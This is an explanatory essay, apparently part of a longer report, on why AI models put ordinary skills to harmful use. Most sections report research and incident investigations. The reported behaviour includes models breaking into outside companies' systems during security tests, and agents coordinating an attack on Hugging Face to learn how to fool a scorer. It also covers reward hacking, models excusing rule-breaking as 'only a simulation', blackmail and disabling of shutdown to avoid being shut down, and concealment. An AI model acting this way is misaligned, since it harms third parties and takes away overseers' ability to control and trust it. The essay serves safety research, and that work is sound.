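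Examining the model's internal activations cannot yet replace these tests. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that recognised flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model deliberately trained to write them. The detector did little better than chance on programs from their own model, which had learned through its reward to mislead.

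## What turns an ordinary skill to a harmful use?

In 2026, several AI models broke into outside companies' computers during security tests. The testers had told the models to attack practice targets, but nobody had told them to attack those companies. Skill alone can't explain this, because a model with the same skill could have stayed within the test or given up. An explanation also has to cover the models' tendencies and what in their training or situation produced them. Some of the clearest evidence comes from experiments that give models the same skill and change only the purpose the skill seems to serve.

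### The same code, with and without a request

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Each answer was code with a security flaw, given without comment or warning. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but after the training it did so more than 80% of the time on similar requests.

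The model's answers on other subjects changed too. When a user complained about her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman, and when a user asked for its thoughts on AI, it wrote that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of harmless questions, it gave such answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend. All 6,000 training answers contained only code, so the broader misbehaviour was a by-product of the training.

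For comparison, the researchers trained models on the same insecure code, but the user in the training examples explicitly asked for security flaws, for instance for educational purposes. Neither these models nor models trained on secure code misbehaved in a similar way on other subjects.

Both groups of models were trained to write the same flawed code, so that training alone can't have caused the broad misbehaviour. The examples differed in the kind of assistant they implied. A helpful assistant would write flawed code for a user who wants to study the flaw. An assistant that gives the code to someone who wants a working program, without mentioning the flaw, is careless or hostile, and a hostile assistant might well give dangerous advice about a marriage. Betley and colleagues therefore propose that the apparent intent behind the answers, as well as their content, caused the misbehaviour.

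The request also changed the wording of the prompts, so a model might learn to behave badly only when a user asks for flawed code, which ordinary questions would not reveal. Betley and colleagues did produce models that misbehaved only when a user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word. Their comparison is good evidence that the stated purpose affects how far misbehaviour spreads, but it can't show that a model that behaved well on ordinary questions would behave well everywhere.

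Willingness to obey harmful requests turned out to be different from the disposition produced by training on insecure code. When the researchers trained models not to refuse harmful requests, the models obeyed them but did not show the same broad misbehaviour. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests but gave harmful answers to innocent questions, so they would be less useful to a thief but more dangerous to an ordinary user.

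Training on an ordinary skill, such as continuing sequences of numbers, can also produce the effect. The researchers told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue number sequences. They then trained GPT-4o on the sequences without that instruction. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The trained model gave misaligned answers, especially when a question had the same format as the training data. Models trained on numbers from an ordinary assistant gave almost no misaligned answers.

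Post-training is not necessary either, since a base model also gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on the insecure code. The researchers had to place their questions inside a computer program because the model otherwise answered everything with more code. The misaligned answers may have come from patterns in the pretraining text, which includes many villains, but the experiment does not show which text mattered.

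In these experiments, the skill was writing insecure code or continuing a list of numbers, and the disposition was a tendency to harm people who asked for nothing harmful. The added training brought out the disposition, but researchers do not yet know why such narrow examples have such a broad effect. The effect was nearly absent in weaker models and rose to about 50% in GPT-4.1, the most recent OpenAI model the researchers tested, which is now well behind the leading systems.

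Stopping the training early would not solve the problem. Betley and colleagues tested copies of another model saved every ten training steps. The models learning secure and insecure code began to write different code before step 40, and their rates of misbehaviour diverged after step 40. The model learning insecure code kept improving at the task as its misbehaviour grew, so no copy had fully learned the task without also learning to misbehave.

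### Asking for the cheat

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests, a form of reward hacking, may learn only a narrow trick, or it may become more willing to cheat in general. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which training on reward hacking produced emergent misalignment, so the broader change is possible.

Developers may be able to limit unwanted behaviour learned in training by asking for it in the training prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on example programs, some of which passed the tests supplied with a task but failed on other inputs. They rewrote the training prompts to ask for that kind of program. When they later left the request out, the models gamed the tests less than models trained on similar examples without it. Across four settings, including one for sycophancy, the method reduced unwanted behaviour without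 much loss of the skills the researchers wanted to teach.

A simplified calculation shows why this might work. Let θ be a model's own tendency to game tests, and b the extra push it gets from a request to do so. The probability that it games them is:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + b)))

Each example of gaming that the model imitates raises θ in proportion to 1 − q, so an example has the most effect when the model was unlikely to behave that way. If θ is −4 and there is no request, q is about 2% and 1 − q is 0.98. If a request adds 6, q is about 88% and 1 − q falls to 0.12. The request already makes the behaviour likely, so the example does much less to change how the model behaves without the request. This fits another result from Wichers and colleagues, who found that the requests that most strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before training were also the most effective during training.

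A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that adding a single system prompt (a standing instruction placed before a conversation) can reduce unwanted side effects of this kind of training. But requesting the behaviour may tie it to certain prompts without removing it. According to *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), the unwanted behaviour can still appear under unrelated prompts, and the method can hinder the learning that developers want. The paper reports better results from adding a small set of examples from different contexts that show only the wanted behaviour.

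In these studies, the skill was writing a program to pass particular tests, which honest programmers also need. The disposition was to pass the tests at the expense of the task, and much of it came from the examples that researchers in all three papers gave the models to imitate. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model finds the cheat itself and the score then reinforces it, so the same change of instructions might work differently.

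### Four break-ins during security tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The assessment is an unusually thorough public attempt to find out why models misused a skill. Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents on July 30, after searching about 141,000 test records. It found the fourth in August, then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

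All four incidents occurred in capture-the-flag exercises from the same outside supplier. The instructions named a fictional target but did not specify which systems were part of the exercise. They also stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as is standard in such tests.

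| Model | What it did | How its written reasoning described the target | How the incident ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated | The session ran out of time while the model was preparing another package |
| An internal research model | Lost access to its assigned target and broke into an unrelated system | Part of a sealed copy of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
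| Opus 4.7, in four separate runs | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, and took users' data | Real, but part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Accidentally disabled its own target, then entered an outside system and read a person's private information | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget |

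People had asked for an attack in every case, but the models chose the outside targets. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the models used basic hacking techniques in the three incidents known at the time. As with Mythos Preview, outsiders can't tell how much of that skill came from security training and how much from ordinary programming.

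In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment. In their written reasoning, the models often described the internet as a simulation, and the company took them to believe it. On that view, the configuration error turned a legitimate exercise into a real attack, and the models had no harmful disposition.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed. It now attributed the incidents to two dispositions: *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing, and *recklessness*, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

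### Would better information have stopped them?

If a false belief caused an attack, correcting the belief should prevent it. Anthropic tested this by *resampling*. Its researchers took the record of an incident, changed what the model had seen at one point, and ran the model again from there.

| Model | What the researchers added or changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | It said the target might be real 88% of the time instead of about 11%, but still left the bounds of the exercise about 45% of the time |
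| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the target was on the public internet | It never continued by the same route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of runs |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | It backed off every time, compared with 5.5% of the time originally |
| Internal research model | Details that made the real company look fictional | It never backed off |
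| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | It went on using the company's site about as often as before (67% against 69%) |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | It used the site 23% of the time, mostly just to read |
| Opus 4.7 | A forceful note from the user forbidding access | It stopped completely |

Mythos 5 gives the strongest evidence against the original explanation. Signs that the system was real greatly changed what the model wrote but had no clear effect on what it did. An unambiguous statement, however, stopped it from publishing the package as planned. Both results make sense if the model needed to be almost certain of harm before it would stop. A cautious person would stop much sooner, because even a modest chance of harming strangers is a good reason not to publish malicious software.

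The model could also recognise the evidence when it wasn't defending a plan. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly reached that judgement for only 1% of its actions. Researchers also interrupted the record of the incident, and when the model conceded some chance of real harm, they asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the concession in 56% of these cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%.

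Momentum may have been part of the problem. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next turn, but 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. The reminder was still in its context in both cases, so forgetting the rule is an unlikely explanation.

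The mistaken belief mattered more for the internal research model, because it always backed off once it concluded in its reasoning that the situation was real. But it was biased in how it reached the mistaken belief. It treated 31% of the evidence it gathered as signs that the internet was real, while a separate copy judged 66% of the same evidence that way.

Whether the model could quit also mattered. When researchers changed the instructions to let the research model abandon a broken task without penalty, it always quit within four turns of finding that its target was gone. In the fourth incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software stopped it. Neither model was determined to attack outsiders for its own sake, and a working way to quit might have prevented both break-ins.

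Opus 4.7 usually acknowledged that the company was real, but claimed to have authorisation because the site was reachable from the exercise and had nearly the right name. When researchers asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that no one had. It attacked less or stopped altogether when there were clear signs that it lacked permission, so its main fault was failing to check whether it was authorised.

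These rates are uncertain because resampling leaves everything the model had done up to that point in the edited record, and a model may continue a harmful course partly because its record already contains one. The rates are also uncertain because other models did most of the grading. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, since a biased grader should affect both conditions similarly.

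The company also examined the models' internal activations, but the results were inconclusive. One of its tools turns activations into written descriptions, which showed signs of "this is real" at 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning described the environment as simulated. These descriptions can include fabricated content, so this is only weak evidence that the model had doubts its reasoning left out.

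### Skill and harm across models

To compare more models, Anthropic built simulated tests based on the incidents. One was a faulty capture-the-flag task whose only solution was outside the permitted systems. Researchers counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Another set of tests used ordinary programming and data work that a model could not finish without trying to leave its *sandbox*, the closed environment it was supposed to work in.

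| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task | Tried to leave its sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A more capable model can be less likely to cause harm, so skill alone does not explain harmful use. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the most capable of the models it compared, yet it did far less harm than Mythos 5 and never tried to leave its sandbox. Most of the models also sometimes crossed boundaries while doing ordinary programming, so recklessness is not limited to security work. In its commentary, Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate in Anthropic's own results.

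The rates do not predict how often these models would do harm in normal use, because an automated auditor set up the situations and tried to draw out bad behaviour. In the capture-the-flag test, every model that did severe harm had first written, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. To find out whether a model would do the same to real people, researchers would need a simulation that the model could not tell from reality.

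### What the search of training found

Anthropic also searched its training for the source of the biased reasoning, which it considered the most worrying part of the Mythos 5 incident. It did not find a single root cause.

Researchers first looked for milder versions of the same behaviour during reinforcement learning. They used another model to flag attempts in which a model recognised a rule, made an excuse for breaking it, and broke it. For Mythos 5, this happened in 3.4% of attempts early in training and 2.0% late. The most common excuse, in 42% of flagged attempts, was that the tests would not check for the violation.

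A smaller group of Mythos 5's training attempts, about 1 in 4,000, resembled the incident more closely. In these, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that the environment was simulated. In one, it used a colleague's credit card without permission because it was in "a sandbox anyway". Most of these attempts were at tasks that involved using websites and applications, and some of those tasks were faulty and had no available solution.

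The model was right that those training tasks were simulated. Anthropic suggests that its models may have become biased towards assuming a simulation when they are unsure, because so many of their training tasks are simulated. If so, Mythos 5 carried this habit from a setting where the assumption was true into one where it was false. This resembles co-option, except that the model reused a way of justifying actions rather than a skill.

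But the evidence that training rewarded the excuse is weak. During Mythos 5's training, the rate of reckless acts with this excuse fell from about 0.65% to 0.14% in the relevant kinds of task. If attempts with the excuse had usually scored better than attempts without it, they should have become more common. A few faulty tasks could still have rewarded the excuse while other tasks pushed the overall rate down. Anthropic's figures show how often the behaviour occurred, but not how those attempts scored.

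Anthropic found a clearer effect when it trained against the behaviour. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early tasks designed to teach models to respect limits, and another version without them. In one kind of task, a legitimate obstacle made success impossible, and the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

The version without the tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. The released version, unlike the other, was also penalized for asking unnecessary questions. That could have contributed too, because a model that avoids asking questions is less likely to check whether it has permission.

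In a later experiment, researchers trained a snapshot of the model from midway through reinforcement learning on a broader set of these tasks. They scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The snapshot averaged 5.2 and the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, while the version with the added tasks averaged 2.8. This is good evidence that such training can reduce biased reasoning, but it does not show what caused it. The new tasks were also more varied than the ones Anthropic had left out, so the experiment does not measure the effect of leaving those out.

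Anthropic has signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. For an initial eight weeks, METR will have access to employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

METR had already investigated a larger break-in involving OpenAI's models. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, on the ExploitGym benchmark. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) showed that about 1,200 had found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did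 not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The attack on Hugging Face began when agents were given impossible tasks in the ExploitGym benchmark. They looked for ways to cheat and soon worked out how to produce the secret strings they were supposed to capture. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed an automated scorer would check *how* they had obtained each string. They attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

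METR infers this motive from the agents' written reasoning. It had AI systems classify the records of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scorer or information about it, and this seemed to be the main motive for about 60. About 30 seemed mainly to want solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The two motives often overlapped, and METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

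The agents were responding to a score they expected from a check that OpenAI had not switched on. They could have submitted the strings and received full marks without attacking Hugging Face.

Unlike Mythos 5, these agents did not usually explain away what they were doing. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found one agent that refused to take part on ethical grounds and another that avoided damaging Hugging Face's systems but otherwise continued. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Better information about the target would probably have made little difference to agents that already knew they had no permission.

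Some agents also helped the others by running risky experiments that might provide information for the group but could ruin their own chances of finishing a task. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in some cases. METR did not investigate whether this training caused the behaviour. If it did, a habit of cooperation that developers wanted for legitimate teamwork helped hundreds of agents carry out an attack.

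In this case, the skills included finding flaws in software, dividing up work and sharing results. The main disposition was a willingness to break known limits for the sake of a score, and the agents' habit of helping each other made that willingness much more dangerous. METR's account of the skills and the disposition is less certain than its detail might suggest, because its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than a thousand very long records. They found that the model sometimes described the agents' conduct too charitably.

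Anthropic later tested whether a history of reward hacking could produce such an attack. It built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident and made the break-ins easy, so that the result would depend more on willingness than on skill. None of the eight production models it tested attacked the simulated company. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained on tasks that encouraged reward hacking attacked it in 38% of runs.

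The ordinary Opus 4.8 was among the models that never attacked. The break-ins were easy, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the result. This is strong evidence that rewarding cheating in training can lead a model to use its skills in more harmful ways. But Anthropic tested only one such variant, in one simulated scenario, and had deliberately trained it to cheat. A model that occasionally gets away with cheating in ordinary training might change less.

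Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say whether its agents had a similar history. METR did not investigate how their behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details of the research model's training from the report. METR does mention one lead, that OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If attempts that used the boards tended to score higher, training would have favoured using them, and the agents would already have had the habit by the July test.

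## How should an investigator treat harmful behaviour built from ordinary skills?

An investigator should ask separately where the skill came from, why the model used it to do harm, and whether training rewarded that use. The answers call for different remedies.

Suppose a user asks a programming model to repair a program that needs a missing file. The model finds a fault in another company's server, breaks in and copies the file. The user tells it to stop, but it copies more files. Five kinds of test could help explain this incident, although each can mislead.

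### Searching the training records

The easiest test is to search the training records for attempts in which the model broke into a machine without permission, then compare their scores with those of other attempts at the same tasks. If the break-ins usually scored higher, training reinforced them. If they scored lower, training discouraged them, and the behaviour needs another explanation. If the records contain no break-ins, the model probably put a skill from other tasks to a new use.

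A search may find nothing because it was too narrow. After finding that its models mentioned goblins and gremlins too often, OpenAI found that they also overused raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It suspected frogs too, but most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

Rare behaviour is also easy to miss in a sample. About 1 in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training attempts closely resembled its later break-in. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 attempts contains no case that rare is:

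(1 − 1/4,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.78

An investigator would need to read about 12,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of the harmful behaviour, and would still have to recognise it.

### Following the behaviour through training

An investigator can give the same tasks to copies of the model saved at different points in training, called checkpoints, and count how often each one tries to break into systems unasked. She should also ask each checkpoint to break into a practice machine, to measure its ability. If ability grew steadily during training on programming tasks but unrequested attempts jumped later, something in the later stage probably changed the model's disposition. She should count failed attempts too, because otherwise a model that always tried but used to fail would seem to have become more willing.

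Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used a trend of this kind to choose between three explanations. In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The team considered these possible causes:

- Training meant to teach good behaviour had accidentally rewarded bad behaviour.
- The models had drawn a bad lesson from other training, such as tasks meant to improve their abilities.
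- Safety training had left a gap. It consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so a model working with software tools might fall back on what pretraining text had taught it about AIs, including science fiction.

The team concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Misbehaviour became less common during reinforcement learning, whereas we would expect it to become more common if that training were rewarding it. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often in a sabotage scenario when the AI in the story was not called Claude. This suggests that training had tied good behaviour partly to the character called Claude.

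The evidence is reasonable, but as with Mythos 5's excuses, the total could fall even if a few tasks were faulty, so following each kind of task separately would help.

### Retraining without the suspected tasks

A trend can't show that a particular set of tasks caused the behaviour. Suppose unrequested break-ins became more common after the developers added security exercises. The developers could retrain from an earlier checkpoint with other tasks in place of the exercises, and compare how often the two models break in unasked.

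If the retrained model no longer breaks in unasked, the exercises contributed, but the model may only have lost the ability. The investigator should check whether it can still break into a practice machine on request. If it continues to break in unasked, the exercises were not necessary. They might still have been sufficient, since two parts of training can each teach the same habit.

One retrained model is rarely enough, because training involves chance. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) trained a model three times to refuse hazardous questions, changing only the random seed. The results averaged 0.42, with a standard deviation of 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines safety with usefulness. With that much variation, a difference between two single runs could easily be luck.

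Fixing the behaviour by adding training gives weaker evidence about its cause. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, and the finished model misbehaved less. This result fits their explanation, but the stories might also have counteracted the effects of a faulty reward.

### Changing the situation

An investigator can also replay the incident with different evidence or instructions, as Anthropic did with its models' break-ins. If the model stops when told clearly that the server is off limits, unclear instructions probably contributed. If it writes that it has no permission but carries on anyway, better information is unlikely to be enough to prevent the behaviour.

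*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* describes more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. How often they did so depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was. Surprisingly, the models obeyed this instruction less often when it was in the system prompt than in the user's message.

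In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Google DeepMind researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in a scenario where it resisted shutdown. They concluded that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they told it that allowing shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting.

Other models did not respond the same way. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that a similar instruction from Palisade Research, which designed the original scenario, usually reduced resistance without ending it, but Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97%. Unclear priorities may therefore explain Gemini's behaviour but not Grok's. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently.

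A change in behaviour can also have several explanations. OpenAI gives the example of a model that learns from specially written documents that its grader prefers a certain style of code. If the model adopts that style, it may be trying to please the grader. But it may have inferred that the user wants the style too, or the documents may just have brought the style to mind. OpenAI therefore makes the grader's preferences conflict with those of the user or the developer, so the model can't satisfy both.

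The invented break-in needs a similar conflict. If the file would both satisfy the user and raise a test score, an investigator can't tell which of these led the model to copy it. The investigator could create a version in which the file raises the score but the user has said he no longer wants it.

### Looking for refinements that help only the harm

Biologists look for details that make sense only for a trait's present use, such as a feather's hooklets. In a model, the corresponding details are skills that make the harmful behaviour more effective and help with nothing else, such as hiding a theft after breaking into a server, which someone repairing the server does not need to do.

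The failures Anthropic studied in simulated workplaces included several kinds of concealment, such as altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. If a model concealed things reliably and in much the same way on many tasks, an investigator would have reason to look for training that rewarded this behaviour.

This test is less reliable for models than for feathers. A hooklet takes many generations to evolve, but a capable model can work out during a single task that deleting a log would hide what it did. A single clever act of concealment is therefore weak evidence that training rewarded concealment. It would be stronger evidence if the model used a trick that fools a check found only in training, and kept using it where that check does not exist.

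Many refinements also have legitimate uses. A bookkeeper alters records to correct them, and a security tester may need to avoid detection to test whether an alarm works.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule provides a way to combine the results. It starts with the odds of an explanation and multiplies them by how much likelier the evidence is if the explanation is true:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

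One possible explanation for the invented incident is that the model has a harmful disposition, meaning that it tends to harm others when this helps with its task. Other explanations include a misunderstanding and a fault in the software around the model. The investigator knows that a break-in happened but has not yet looked at the details, and she puts the odds of a harmful disposition at 1 to 20. All the numbers here are invented.

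| Evidence | Chance with a harmful disposition | Chance without one | Factor | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1 to 20 | 4.8% |
| The break-in was skilful | 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 to 20 | 4.8% |
| The model continued after the user told it to stop | 60% | 10% | 6 | 6 to 20 | 23% |

The model's skill at breaking in is not evidence of intent, because a model that learned to find faults while repairing programs would break in just as skilfully by mistake as on purpose. Continuing after being told to stop is stronger evidence that the break-in was deliberate, although other explanations remain more likely. The model would have had a 40% chance of stopping when told if the break-in was deliberate, and a 90% chance otherwise. Stopping would therefore have multiplied the odds of intent by 40%/90%, lowering them to 1 to 45.

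The result changes if the skill has no benign use. Suppose the model also forged, with practised ease, one particular employee's approval in the server's access records. Ordinary training would seldom produce such a skill. If the investigator expects to see it in 30% of cases with a harmful disposition and 3% of cases without one, it multiplies the odds of a harmful disposition by 10 instead of 1. The odds become 10 to 20, and the model's persistence multiplies them by 6, to 60 to 20, a probability of 75%.

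That factor of 10 could easily be too high. The developers might have taught the model to forge approvals in order to test an alarm, or the model might have worked out the method on the spot. In either case, the skill would be weak evidence about the model's disposition, even if the skill had no other use.

Persistence can also be misleading, as it was with the early version of Opus 4.6 that tried to quit but could not. If a stop button is broken, a model will continue whatever its disposition, so its persistence has a factor of 1. An investigator also should not multiply by 6 again each time the model ignores the same instruction to stop in one session, since a single misunderstanding could explain every instance.

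### Does the origin matter if the model is dangerous now?

A model that can break into a bank is dangerous however it learned to do so, so its training history is irrelevant to decisions about who should have access to it. A thief benefits equally whether training rewarded the skill in practice attacks or in repairs. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview largely because of what it could do.

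Knowing the behaviour's origin can help the investigator predict what the model will do in a new situation. If the model learned to break in because of a faulty score, it should do so most often where a stolen file would raise a score. If unclear instructions were the cause, it should respect any limit that someone states plainly. The investigator can write down these predictions and test the model in new situations. Knowing the origin has helped only if the predictions are more accurate than a forecast based on the model's ability and past rate of break-ins alone.

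Some evidence suggests that knowing a model's training history helps. Kutasov and colleagues trained two versions of Claude Sonnet 4. One learned from about 85 million tokens of scenarios like the blackmail tests, in which the AI behaved well. The other learned from 3 million tokens of conversations in which the AI advised users facing ethical dilemmas. The two did about equally well on the tests, but the version trained to give advice did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Only their training history, not their test scores, could have suggested which one would behave better elsewhere.

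Released models followed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone when tested. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios. The two models also differ in other ways, so the experiment with Sonnet 4 is better evidence. Anthropic's simulation of the Hugging Face attack also supports using a model's training history, because only the model trained to cheat carried out the attack.

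An explanation for one harmful act may not apply to another. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind saw scheming for self-preservation almost disappear when they removed language that stressed the importance of the goal. A separate team tested, without such language, whether models would protect *other* models. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had worked well with. Removing that language would therefore not have prevented this behaviour.

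A harmless origin doesn't make the present behaviour an accident. A model may have learned to find faults by repairing programs and still choose to use one against a stranger, knowing that it has no permission. Its desire to finish the user's task may also be harmless. A comment on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* makes this point about shutdown, arguing that more capable systems will recognise that resisting it is only one of many unwanted actions that would help them reach their goals. If a model disables its off switch to finish some arithmetic, learning that it had no wish to survive is only partly reassuring.

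A break-in is closer to an accident if the model took reasonable care to understand its situation and would have stopped had it understood. Anthropic's revised assessment of its models' break-ins depended on whether the models had taken that care.

### Choosing a remedy

The choice of remedy depends on which part of the explanation the tests support. An incident may need several.

| Finding | Remedy | What could still go wrong |
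|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded the harmful use | Correct the score and retrain | Models already trained keep the habit |
| The model tends to misuse a skill it learned for other tasks | Train the disposition in varied situations | The model may still misbehave in unfamiliar ones |
| Users ask the model to do harm | Limit who can use the skill, and for what | Legitimate users lose help too |
| The harm requires specialised knowledge | Remove the knowledge or restrict its use | A user may supply the missing knowledge |

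Correcting a score helps future models more than existing ones. GPT-5.5 still had the goblin habit, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress mentions of the creatures. It also published a command that lets users remove the instruction. A removable instruction is adequate for a habit of mentioning goblins, but it would be a poor safeguard against break-ins.

Training the disposition works better when the examples include reasons. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a temptation like those in the tests and did not give in. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail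 from 65% to 19%.

The team also added descriptions of software tools to safety exercises that had been plain chats. The model did not need the tools in these exercises, but the change made it misbehave less in later tests where it had to use them. These results come from simulated dilemmas and older models. Several of Anthropic's later models still broke into real companies' systems, so good results in such tests do not guarantee good behaviour in security work.

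### Removing knowledge before a model learns it

A developer can also try to prevent a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They compiled a list of technical terms from research papers and flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining text. A milder filter passed the flagged documents to a small language model and removed only those the model classified as hazardous.

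The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the different versions of the text. They measured hazardous knowledge with harmless questions about related facts. In one format the model was shown all four answers together. In the other it assessed each answer separately, which makes it harder to guess by comparing the choices. Random guessing would give a score of about 25%.

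| Filter | Hazardous questions, answers together | Hazardous questions, answers separate | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict throughout training | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict at first, mild in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Mild throughout training | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering reduced hazardous knowledge to about the level of guessing in the harder format, with little or no loss on the general tests, and added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of hazardous text. This was far harder than with earlier safeguards, which usually fail within a few hundred training steps.

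Filtering may harm the abilities of leading systems more than it harmed these models, which were small and weak even for their size and so had fewer advanced abilities to lose. A filter that removes 8% of documents may also do damage that four standard tests cannot detect.

Filtering also does not stop a model from using information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered hazardous questions well. An agent that can search the web might find such passages itself. A separate safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text helped, but it failed when the researchers both supplied the passage and retrained the model on hazardous text.

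Filtering training data is a poor way to correct a harmful disposition. O'Brien and colleagues note that when other researchers filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving. They suggest that a model learns precise scientific facts from a small number of documents, whereas it can develop a tendency such as rudeness without learning any particular fact. If they are right, removing security manuals might make a model worse at breaking into systems, but it would not make the model less willing to try.

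### Marking knowledge instead of removing it

Lee and colleagues instead teach a model the hazardous answers deliberately. They place a special token before hazardous sentences in biology papers and train an existing model on the marked text. They then train it to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and to refuse some of the same questions when it is absent. The public service never supplies the token, so the model should refuse hazardous questions there.

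The team asked a 14-billion-parameter model to answer both hazardous questions and ordinary virology questions in its own words. They compared their method with simple refusal training and with RMU, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model.

| Method | Hazardous questions answered correctly | Virology questions answered correctly | Virology questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.7% | 34.3% | 0% |
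| Marking | 5.3% | 29.5% | 30.1% |
| Simple training to refuse | 2.0% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
| Erasure (RMU) | 8.4% | 24.7% | 0% |

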